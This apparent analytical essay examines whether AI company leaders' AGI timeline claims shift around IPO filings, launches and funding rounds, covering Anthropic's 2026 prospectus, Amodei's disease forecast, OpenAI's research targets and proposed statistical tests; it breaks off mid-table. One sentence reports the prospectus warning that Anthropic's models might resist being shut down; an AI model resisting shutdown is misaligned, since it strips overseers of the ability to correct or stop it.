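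The sale was a kind of natural experiment, because the audience and the legal rules varied while the company stayed the same. The prospectus and the investor day both addressed investors, so a difference between their timeline claims would point to the rules or the format. The television interview and the investor day were a month apart and had different audiences, so a difference between them could be an audience effect. Coxon's resignation complicates both comparisons because it changed what everyone wanted to ask the company.

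### Did the prospectus date powerful AI?

In 2025 Anthropic told the White House, Congress and the public to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The share sale took place just as that period began, so buyers had good reason to ask whether the forecast still stood.

The accounts most likely to have reported a date for powerful AI in Anthropic's filing don't mention one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the filing section by section, and none of its ten main takeaways is such a date. The Reuters report on the draft, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), doesn't give one either. The filing is roughly 300 pages long and could still contain a date, but if Anthropic had repeated "late 2026 or early 2027" to people buying its shares in late 2026, it would probably have made headlines.

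The closest thing to a timeline claim came in the amended prospectus of 2 November. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that future models may soon reach the company's threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, translates the prospectus passage at length. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and expectations for its next generation of models, and stated that no current model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had noticed large accelerations in its own research only after they happened.

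"Soon" is vaguer than the dates from 2025, but firmer than what Anthropic had published in June. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of AI development that dates the last stage, "Closing the loop", only as "20XX?". The article also called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", though it said it might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Part of the difference is that the two documents describe different milestones. The June article was about AI that could design and build its successor entirely by itself. The threshold in the November filing is about how fast AI drives progress, and a company could cross it with people still in charge of development, as Anthropic promised they would be.

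As the sale approached, the wording moved towards an earlier date, and it did so in the document where a mistake carries the most legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should make a company vaguer, but this passage was in the section on risks, where a company can get into trouble by failing to warn that self-improving AI is close. The same date would be riskier in the description of the business, where the company could be accused of promising a benefit too early. Lawyers could therefore have added the passage out of caution, or in answer to a question from the SEC, whatever Amodei believed.

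Sceptics could also call it advertising, as IT之家 notes, because a prospectus has to sell the shares as well as disclose the risks. On Mowshowitz's reading, closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who accepts that plan would take "soon" as good news.

Two weeks earlier, in mid-October, Jack Clark had publicly made the bolder claim that the singularity had begun, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the sale. The singularity usually means the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to foresee the results. Clark was therefore saying that something close to what the filing placed in the near future was already happening. The two claims can be reconciled, because a process can begin before it crosses a threshold, and Clark was not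 writing a legal document. Still, Clark, a co-founder, made his claim in the weeks before a listing, when lawyers generally advise executives to avoid predictions.

The absence of a date for powerful AI from the prospectus wouldn't favour either hypothesis, because fear of liability could keep such a date out of any prospectus. The confidential drafts could be more informative. If the June draft included a date that was gone by October, someone must have decided to remove it.

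### A warning without a number

In the draft, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase the public version kept, and that its own models might resist being shut down. The Straits Times reports that risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages of the draft's main text, against 48 for the description of the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the public filing of roughly 300. Risks therefore filled about 31% of each version, so the company did not cut back its warnings before publishing them.

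Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. It also acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared the concern about existential risk.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had nearly the opposite impression. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice", treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. What the draft says about money gives him some support. Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear, and did not disclose what it spent.

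Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because Nolan compares the filing with other prospectuses, next to which it is extraordinary, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say, next to which it is mild. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Hubinger gave a probability and a deadline. According to 字母榜, Coxon said that some of his colleagues sincerely believed AI might kill everyone before 2030. The sentence the press quoted from the prospectus gives neither a probability nor a date. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful here because it keeps the company constant, although Hubinger and Coxon were speaking for themselves.

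Hubinger's estimate is also about the danger of AI rather than its timing. It limits timelines only weakly, because a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years requires at least a 10% chance that AI becomes capable of it by then. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2027 could accept that, and so could someone who expected it in 2040 but wasn't very sure.

There are innocent reasons for mild wording. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that Semafor names as working on the listing, would have written "could" in a risk factor for almost any client. Amodei's preference for restraint also predates the sale. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised earlier warnings for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and asked for a sober discussion. In the same passage he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were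 in 2023".

The signed warning about existential risk doesn't settle whether Anthropic believes in the danger. An article by The State of AI argues that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", until the company had to describe it in a filing that its officers and directors sign. But a warning in a prospectus also carries little legal risk, because it protects the company against investors who complain later, and investors are unlikely to sue over a predicted catastrophe that didn't happen. Signing a reassurance that the danger was small would have been much riskier.

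### What investors heard in person

By the investor day on 14 October, the draft's warning had been in the news for two weeks. *史上最大IPO”路演现场：营收暴增，却只字不提“灭绝* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters account of the event based on two people who attended. Executives reported quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, and aimed for an annual rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. They also showed how the company used its own AI, including to help design chips. Amodei stressed safety, but nobody mentioned human extinction.

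凤凰网 calls this a change of context rather than hypocrisy, since a filing has to disclose the risks and an investor event has to justify the valuation. That seems about right. Investors were the audience for both, so a difference in audience can't explain the change. The guests may also have already read about the warning, and the evidence that nobody mentioned it is weak because it relies on two people's memories.

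The contrast with the television interview is more suggestive. On CBS, Amodei had called the exponential pace of AI a "warning sign" and asked for a slowdown. A month later he was asking investors to finance a company that planned to keep up with the fastest AI developers. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It had released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

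Amodei could tell the same person, without contradiction, that everyone should slow down together and that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But a television viewer and a shareholder would have come away with quite different ideas of what Anthropic was about to do, much as the EPA and shareholders did with the oil companies Coleman studied.

There is evidence against the obvious explanation for the silence about extinction, which is that the subject frightens investors. In September, Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported that a possible apocalypse seemed "surprisingly bullish", presumably because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful. Investors then paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*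 (2026). If investors didn't mind the warning, Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding the subject in the room.

Some investors did mind. On investor day, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, asked Amodei to pause the listing. Levine oversees public pension funds worth more than $325 billion, of which about $7 million was indirectly invested in Anthropic. According to 字母榜, he cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's essay and the draft prospectus. He argued that a company that wanted caution about AI should be equally cautious about selling shares. Statements made to the public had reached an investor within weeks, so Amodei could not have kept the two audiences separate even if he had wanted to.

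In August, the technology investor Gavin Baker had made the opposite objection, telling Amodei that his warnings were turning Americans against AI and data centres and that he should say more good things about his industry. Amodei accepted that public hostility was a serious problem but blamed a lack of trust, not the warnings. Weeks later, with a share sale approaching, he published the slowdown essay. That would be a strange way to please investors like Baker, so it counts modestly in favour of the sincere-belief hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if Peck had found that investors disliked such talk.

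Anthropic was also losing some of its older supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the AI safety movement that had helped create it.

### The disease prediction

Amodei made his boldest dated claim to investors in the roadshow video, which ran for about 42 minutes. After naming cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness, he said, "These will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade," according to the transcript in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) called it his latest wild prediction.

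Amodei's prediction restated an earlier one in new words. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compared it with his October 2024 essay, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026) summarised two versions from the period in between.

| When | Audience | Claim | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Readers of his essay | Major diseases largely beaten 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | 2031–36 if powerful AI came in 2026 |
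| 2025 | Viewers of *60 Minutes* | AI working with top scientists could fit a century of medical progress into 5–10 years | None, since it depends on when the work starts |
| September 2026 | Readers of an essay | AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years | 2031–36 |
| November 2026 | Investors and anyone watching the video | Four groups of disease "relics of the past" in under ten years | Before November 2036 |

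The last two rows are a fairly good matched comparison because they have the same speaker and nearly the same milestone, and are only two months apart. The date didn't change. Readers heard a range that included the possibility of five years, while investors heard only its outer limit, so the investors' version was, if anything, more cautious.

The rest of the claim became bolder. In the 2024 essay, the timeline began only once powerful AI arrived, and Amodei described a different goal for each of the four diseases. The video omits that condition and applies one phrase, "relics of the past", to all four. That is also a harder milestone than a cure, because a treatment for heart disease has to reach the people who have it. It is difficult to judge whether he hedged less than in his September essay, because 凤凰网 summarises that essay in Chinese, and translation is more likely to lose hedges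 than dates.

The sale is only one possible reason for the bolder wording. By late 2026 Amodei may have thought powerful AI was so close that the condition no longer mattered. A promotional video also has less room for conditions than an essay. He had already been nearly as bold on *60 Minutes*, where he suggested AI might help double the human lifespan. Journalists then changed the claim again. TechSpot's headline said he promised to eliminate cancer, while EconoTimes' headline said the diseases would become "less intractable".

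Without the condition, the claim implies a rough date for powerful AI. If Amodei still thought medicine would need five to ten years after powerful AI arrived, eliminating the diseases by November 2036 would require powerful AI to arrive by late 2031 if five years were enough, and to exist already if it took the full ten. That fits both his company's earlier forecasts of "late 2026 or early 2027" and a forecast of 2030, so investors could not have learned from the video whether his timeline had slipped by a few years.

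Amodei's treatment of the risks differed most clearly between audiences. His next sentence in the video was about the company that "gets the risks right", which he believed would also have society's permission to operate. He had presented risk to CBS viewers as a reason to slow down, and he now presented it to investors as a reason to prefer Anthropic. When he gave the general public a similar medical forecast, a hundred years of progress in ten, he also warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control, as Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports. All of these statements could come from one set of beliefs, but he was selective in what he emphasized, and this affected how he used AI's dangers in his arguments more than the date he predicted.

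### OpenAI and SpaceX

Anthropic's statements might have changed between June and November because of the sale or because of the news. A company that faced the same news without a sale would help to separate the two. OpenAI is a close match, since it had also filed a draft prospectus by June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but its listing is now expected in 2027. Its leaders' language still became bolder. Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, about a month before Clark declared that the singularity had begun, and Altman joined the call for a slowdown that month. This suggests that progress in AI influenced the change more than Anthropic's timetable did. But OpenAI still intended to sell shares eventually, and Brockman was launching a product when he spoke.

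SpaceX, which owns xAI and also launches people into space, listed in June. By comparison, its prospectus devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its main text, or 14%, to risk factors, according to The Straits Times. Its AI warnings included the risk that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok might produce explicit or abusive material and harm the company's reputation. According to Reuters, few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

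DMNews argues that Anthropic included its warning because securities law requires it. The same law applied to SpaceX, whose chief executive has given even earlier dates than Amodei and has also warned for years that AI could be dangerous, so the law can't fully explain why Anthropic wrote so much more. Some of the difference must come from their businesses, since AI is nearly everything Anthropic sells but only part of what SpaceX sells. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the responsible development of AI against its shareholders' profits. Its own head of alignment research had just said publicly that AI might kill everyone, so leaving extinction out of the prospectus would have been difficult to defend in court.

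## Do the claims cluster around funding rounds and product launches?

OpenAI and Anthropic often publish their views of the future within days of launching a product or filing to sell shares. It is much less clear whether the dates they predict move closer at those times. In the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026, their claims became softer about as often as they became bolder, and nobody appears to have tested this systematically.

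The idea that timelines follow funding cycles is mostly an assertion. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves states it in one sentence, without a citation or any comparison with the dates of funding rounds. The paper does contain enough dates for a crude comparison. It includes five dated predictions by AI company leaders, from Legg's in 2011 to one by Hassabis in June 2025, and two large investments in OpenAI, in January 2023 and April 2025. No prediction was made in the same month as either investment.

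Five predictions are far too few to refute the idea, and some of the paper's dates are unreliable. Belsunces dates an open letter calling for a pause in AI training to 22 March 2023, but also says it came six days after a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. This error does little harm to an argument about rhetoric, but similar errors would ruin a test of timing.

The theory is also hard to refute. Belsunces argues that AGI's promoters present it as both imminent and distant, so that investors hurry and nobody can hold the promoters to a date. Either a near or a distant date before a funding round would fit that account.

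### More claims or nearer dates?

The suspicion combines two predictions, that executives make more timeline claims near an event and that those claims have shorter horizons. Suppose an executive usually mentions AGI about once a month and always says it is five years away. If she mentions it eight times in the month of a launch, her claims have clustered but her horizon has not changed. Another executive might make one claim a month all year and shorten her horizon to three years only when raising money.

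An increase in claims around a funding round or launch is the weaker evidence, because journalists want more interviews when a company has news. For example, Altman's best-known remark about AGI from the week GPT-5 launched, in August 2025, was an answer to a CNBC interviewer's question. A researcher should therefore count claims per interview and record who raised the subject.

Hassabis raised the subject himself at Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, ending two hours of product announcements by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that his team had "debated it back and forth" and that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking. This is good evidence that a company can plan a timeline remark as part of a launch, but not that Hassabis disbelieved what he said.

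### How many claims would fall near an event by chance?

AI companies have so many launches and deals that many claims will fall near one by chance. Suppose a company has ten events a year at random times, and the event window runs from 14 days before each event to 14 days after it. One window covers 29 days, or about 8% of the year, so a randomly chosen day has about a 92% chance of falling outside it. The chance of falling outside all ten is about 0.92 to the tenth power, or roughly 44%. It is slightly higher because some windows run past the end of the year, so the ten windows together cover about 55% of days.

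If an executive made 20 claims on random days, about 11 would fall inside a window. A researcher would need at least 16 inside a window to call the result significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a count that high less than 5% of the time. Fifteen would be too few, because chance produces 15 or more about 5.5% of the time.

The threshold depends heavily on the width of the windows and the spacing of the events:

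| Ten events a year | Window on each side | Days covered | Claims expected inside, out of 20 | Claims needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly spaced | 14 days | 55% | 11 | 16 |
| Randomly spaced | 3 days | 17.5% | 3.5 | 7 |
| Evenly spaced | 14 days | 79% | 16 | 20 |

Sixteen claims out of 20 would therefore be striking if the events were randomly spaced but ordinary if they were evenly spaced. Adding more kinds of event also raises the baseline. With 20 randomly spaced events a year, the windows cover about 80% of days. A critic who counts every model, partnership and share sale can find an event near almost any quotation, so a researcher has to fix the list of events and the width of the windows before looking at the claims.

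Funding rounds are especially hard to date because a company may talk to investors for months before it announces a deal. OpenAI's round of April 2025 raised up to $40 billion. In February, Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view". That claim falls outside a 14-day window around the round but inside a three-month one. Fortune (2025) quoted it on 28 March, in an article about researchers who regarded such claims as marketing spin. Dating the claim by that article would place it much closer to the deal than it was.

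### A permutation test

The calculation above treats every claim as independent, but claims come in bursts. An executive who gives five interviews in one week has made something closer to one decision to speak than five. A permutation test deals with this by comparing the real calendar with shifted versions of itself:

1. List the events and the claims for a period of, say, 104 weeks, using rules written in advance.
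2. Count the claims that fall inside an event window.
3. Move every event one week later, and move any event that runs off the end of the calendar back to the beginning.
4. Count the claims inside the windows again.
5. Repeat until the events have been in all 104 possible positions, including the real one.
6. Work out the share of positions that capture at least as many claims as the real one.

That share is the p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the claims were unrelated to the events. If 13 claims fall inside the real windows, and 13 or more fall inside the windows at 16 of the 104 positions, the p-value is about 15%, and the clustering could easily be luck. Moving the whole calendar preserves the gaps between events and the bursts of claims, and moving it in whole weeks also keeps weekday announcements on weekdays.

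The same procedure works for horizons. In steps 2 and 4, instead of counting claims, the researcher subtracts the average horizon outside the windows from the average horizon inside them. A difference of minus one year on the actual calendar would be persuasive evidence of shorter horizons inside the windows if hardly any of the shifted calendars produced a difference as large.

### Allowing for the speaker and the month

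A permutation test can show that horizons shorten near events, but some speakers are always more optimistic, and some months bring news that affects everyone. A regression can estimate these influences together:

horizon = speaker effect + month effect + milestone effect + β × window + error

The variable "window" is 1 if the speaker's own company has an event within 14 days and 0 otherwise. The speaker effect absorbs differences between speakers, such as Musk and Hassabis. The month effect absorbs changes that affected everyone that month, including the passage of time, which shortens the horizon of anyone who sticks to a date. β is then the change in horizon associated with an event. A β of −0.5 would mean that executives' horizons were half a year shorter near their own company's events.

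Suppose Altman's average horizon falls from five years in March to four in April, when OpenAI launches a model. Hassabis's horizon falls from seven years to six and a half over the same period, with no event in either month. The regression attributes half of Altman's one-year drop to news that both men saw, and the other half to the launch.

This comparison only works if some of the speakers have no event at the time. From 25 May to 2 June 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all within 14 days of one. Google held its conference on 19 May, Anthropic announced its draft prospectus on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own on 8 June. SpaceX also went public in June. A regression therefore has the least to compare during the period that critics find most suspicious.

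With only four or five speakers, the usual formulas would also overstate the precision of β. A researcher can instead re-estimate β for each shifted calendar and see how unusual the estimate from the real calendar is.

### The calendar for OpenAI and Anthropic

The table below illustrates how real claims can be coded, but six cases are too few for a test. It includes events between January 2025 and September 2026 where the company involved made a well-known timeline claim in the same month or the next. The last column compares each claim with what the company's leaders had said before.

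| Event | Company | Claim | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview of Claude Code, February 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Firmer |
| Launch of GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 is not AGI, and "AGI" is not a very useful term | Softer |
| Completed restructuring, October 2025 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | More specific |
| Draft prospectus, 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | AI may build its successors in "20XX?" | Vaguer |
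| Draft prospectus, 8 June 2026 | OpenAI | AI may do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028 | Same date, easier milestone |
| Launch of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Nearer |

Three claims became bolder and three became softer or vaguer. If both directions were equally likely, at least five of the six claims would move in the predicted direction by chance about 11% of the time, so all six would have to do so for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The selection rule also leaves out events with no well-known claim near them, such as OpenAI's $40 billion round, and these would count against clustering.

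Anthropic did not fully control the timing of the claim in the first row, because the White House's request for ideas determined roughly when it would appear. Occasions that someone else schedules, such as consultations, hearings and the Davos meeting each January, are useful for this reason. If executives gave shorter horizons at Davos in the years when they were raising money, the choice of when to speak could not explain the difference.

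### OpenAI's research targets

The best single case for the suspicion is a livestream on 28 October 2025, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave target dates for automating the company's own research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A writer at The Information was struck by how specific these dates were.

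OpenAI announced its most precise timeline, a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, just after it finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, noted that the conversion opened new ways to raise capital. Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025) reported Altman's view that the new structure would support the research timetable.

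Chance doesn't plausibly explain the timing, because OpenAI chose when to hold the livestream. But a company can choose when to publish a date without changing the date itself. A company that has just reorganised has an obvious reason to explain its plans, and not only to investors. Altman also said at the time that OpenAI might totally fail to meet the goals, which would be unusual in a sales pitch.

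OpenAI's later statements are more informative. In June 2026 its target was still March 2028, and in September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" toward the same month, so the horizon shrank from 29 months to 21 and then to 18. If OpenAI had shortened its timeline for the occasion, the date should have moved later once the occasion had passed, much as share prices fell back after hyped investor conferences. However, abandoning a public target is embarrassing, so OpenAI might have kept even a date it had chosen for effect.

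The milestone changed more than the date did. Earlier claims described a "fully autonomous" researcher, but *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) stated a belief that, by March 2028, AI may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its human staff. The same essay still listed an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three goals. By September, OpenAI was again describing a system that could set its own research questions. Recording only the dates would have missed both changes.

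OpenAI also announced in September that it had met the first target on time, with a system that could "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". By its own measure, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. This counts in favour of OpenAI's forecasting, but less so because OpenAI also decided what counted as meeting the target.

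### Two weeks in June 2026

Anthropic sent regulators its draft prospectus on 1 June. On 4 June it argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. On 8 June OpenAI announced its own draft prospectus, and Altman and Pachocki published their essay calling for an international organisation able to slow development when needed. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had released their most powerful models yet within the same two weeks, along with free tools for developers.

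InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) describes the OpenAI essay as implicitly "an investor pitch" and says its publication on the day of the filing was "unlikely to be coincidental". The timing was probably deliberate. OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, but that doesn't explain why it published the essay the same day.

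The content of the claims fits the suspicion less well than their timing. A company using timelines to raise its share price would be expected to give its nearest and firmest dates that week, but OpenAI gave a softer version of an old target, and Anthropic put question marks in place of the year. Legal caution before a share sale might explain both. InvestmentNews may still be right that the essay was a pitch, because comparing AI to rural electrification and promising everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" can impress investors without an earlier date.

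The OpenAI and Anthropic IPO filings should probably count as one event in a test. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic, and Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) described a race between the companies to go public. Each company may have hurried its filing, its model or its paper because of the other, so treating the filings as independent could count the same burst of competition twice.

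Axios also reported that OpenAI was working toward a tender offer, in which existing shareholders, often including staff, can sell some of their shares. A calendar without tender offers would miss the times when insiders at a private company gain most directly from a high share price. Tender offers are harder to track than launches because companies don't have to announce them.

### When Altman lowers expectations

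Altman has several times made AGI sound further away when his company had something to sell. The clearest case is his post of 20 January 2025 telling followers to cut their expectations. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, explained what led to it. OpenAI had previewed its o3 reasoning model the month before, and its staff, including Altman, had been promoting the new models online. Some fans took their posts as hints that AGI already existed. The writer Gwern Branwen then speculated that OpenAI might have found a way for its models to produce the data needed to train better ones.

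Three days before Altman objected, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had also complained of "vague AI hype" and written that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". If the company had wanted the shortest possible timeline to circulate while it promoted a new model, it could have let the rumours spread.

But lowering expectations can also be good marketing. People who expect a model to be AGI will be disappointed if it is merely good. In the same post, Altman also promised "some cool stuff" soon. A company may gain most by saying that AGI is a few years away and that the next product isn't it. That would explain why Altman wrote in early January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, then told people two weeks later to calm down.

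The launch of GPT-5 followed the same pattern. Altman told reporters that the model was not AGI, partly because it could not learn continuously, but he called it "a significant step along the path to AGI", Semafor reported. That week he also told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super* (2025). He still expected AI to make breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years, as Sun (2025) noted in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*.

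In June, two months before GPT-5 launched, Altman told a business conference that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter" because people define it differently (AI Magazine, 2025). The timing counts against the idea that he disowned the term because GPT-5 had fallen short of it. OpenAI may also have had a contractual reason to be careful with the word. Belsunces cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system that earned at least $100 billion in profits.

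Altman's dates were not especially early compared with his rivals'. In September 2025, a month before the restructuring was complete, Quiroz-Gutierrez described Altman's forecast of extraordinarily capable models by 2030 as slightly less optimistic than others in the industry. Amodei was predicting that AI would beat people at almost everything by 2027, and Musk that it would surpass the smartest human the following year.

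These statements make the strategic-messaging hypothesis more specific. If Altman manages expectations to suit OpenAI's products, he should play down what will happen in the next few months and play up what will happen in a few years. A test that averaged the two kinds of claim could miss both adjustments because they could cancel out. A researcher would need to analyse them separately and commit to the prediction before seeing the results, since otherwise the hypothesis could be made to fit anything Altman said.

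### A new model is both evidence and a product

The biggest obstacle to any timing test is that the events that give executives a reason to exaggerate also give them a reason to change their minds. Anthropic's June paper shows how strong the evidence for changing their minds can be. In one test, Claude models had to speed up code for training a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The length of software task that models could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months earlier.

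Anthropic extended that trend to predict that by 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks. This is a timeline claim, though a coder searching only for AGI dates would miss it. Anthropic made the prediction three days after filing to sell shares, but also just after seeing results that should have shortened anyone's forecast.

One way to separate the explanations is to look at when executives learned about a model. Anthropic's charts show that its staff used Mythos Preview before the company released it. An executive responding to the evidence should have changed his forecast during internal testing, while one promoting the model had most reason to change it at the launch. But an executive may keep quiet about an impressive model until the public can see it, which complicates the comparison.

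Outside forecasters provide another check, since they see much of the same evidence and have less to gain commercially. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts that several researchers and executives made between 2023 and April 2026. During 2025, the dates given by Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the public forecasting site Metaculus all moved later. Everyone in the comparison who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

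Amodei therefore became more cautious in a year when outsiders did too, although he still had investors to impress. This is moderately good evidence that he changes his dates in response to news about AI. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect around particular funding rounds, because FutureSearch stretched some people's definitions to make the forecasts comparable and grouped them into four points in time, which would hide an effect that lasted two weeks.

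Shorter forecasts around a funding round are hard to interpret, because a better model can both attract money and shorten a forecast. Month effects in a regression control for news that everyone shares, but not for what a company knows about its own unreleased models. The most useful events would be those with money at stake and no new model, such as a tender offer in a month with little AI news. If timelines shortened around such an event and lengthened again afterwards, technical progress would be a poor explanation.

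Hassabis's case again counts partly against the funding motive. A week after his "singularity" remark, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. In January he had said five to ten years, so his estimate had moved closer without a funding round, and he said the reason was that agents had started to work. He also made an admission that is rare for an executive, saying that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he had chosen them to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. That admission was about his metaphor, and the date he gave was close to one he had given before.

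### "Always two years away"

Many critics have noticed a different pattern, in which the predicted date moves later every year and the horizon never shrinks. This conflicts with the suspicion that executives time their hype to suit investors, because an executive who always says "two years" does not shorten his horizon before a funding round. Yet critics often treat the pattern as more evidence of such timing.

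Musk comes closest to the pure pattern. In late 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. By September 2025 he was predicting that AI would surpass the smartest human in 2026. In less than a year, his date for nearly the same milestone had moved back by a year. He has made similar promises about fully self-driving cars in most years since 2015.

The case against Amodei is weaker. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. In February 2025 he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027, and almost certain by 2030. Between the midpoints of the two ranges, his predicted date slipped by about 11 months in 18 months. The second milestone was also harder, because sounding educated for an hour is much easier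 than doing original science. OpenAI's date of March 2028, by contrast, did not change in 11 months.

A speaker can honestly push back a predicted date every year without changing their mind. Suppose someone believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within two years is then 51%, so "even odds within two years" is a fair summary. If AGI has not arrived a year later, the same belief still implies even odds within two years.

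If such a speaker's belief in a 30% yearly chance were correct, there would be a 49% chance of AGI not arriving in any given two-year period, and about a 3% chance of it not arriving in five such periods in a row. Someone who had said "two years" for a decade should therefore have concluded that the yearly chance was lower than 30%. Continuing to say it would be evidence of stubbornness or salesmanship, though it would be impossible to tell which from the record alone. The current leaders' claims about AGI mostly do not go back far enough for this test.

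Forecasters with no product to sell have also pushed their dates back. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026, two years later than its estimate a year earlier. The forecast uses a strict definition that includes robotics, so the year isn't comparable with Musk's or Amodei's. But it draws on nearly 2,000 responses, and few of the forecasters can have been raising money for an AI company.

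## Do executives act, and speak in private, as if they believed their dates?

In the private messages that have become public, OpenAI's founders gave dates about as near as the ones AI executives give other audiences, which moderately favours the sincere-belief hypothesis. The companies' spending is harder to interpret. Anthropic has agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, a large bet on growth, but Amodei has refused to buy as much as his own dates seem to call for.

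An executive usually has less reason to mislead a colleague than the public, because the colleague sees much of the same evidence and will act on the answer. Spending can be even better evidence, since an executive who thinks AGI is twenty years away would probably expect to lose money by building data centres that only AGI could fill. But founders also write to colleagues to recruit them, hurry them or ask for money, and a company may buy chips mainly because its rivals are buying them.

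### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Most of the available messages come from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded as a nonprofit in 2015. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a for-profit business without his knowledge. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. OpenAI (2024) had already published many of the founders' emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits.

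Three of the emails give a rough date for AGI or something like it:

| Date | Writer | Readers | Claim about timing | What the writer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk | Sutskever, Brockman and Altman | DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10%, but maybe not 50%, by 2018–19 | Better recruits and more urgency |
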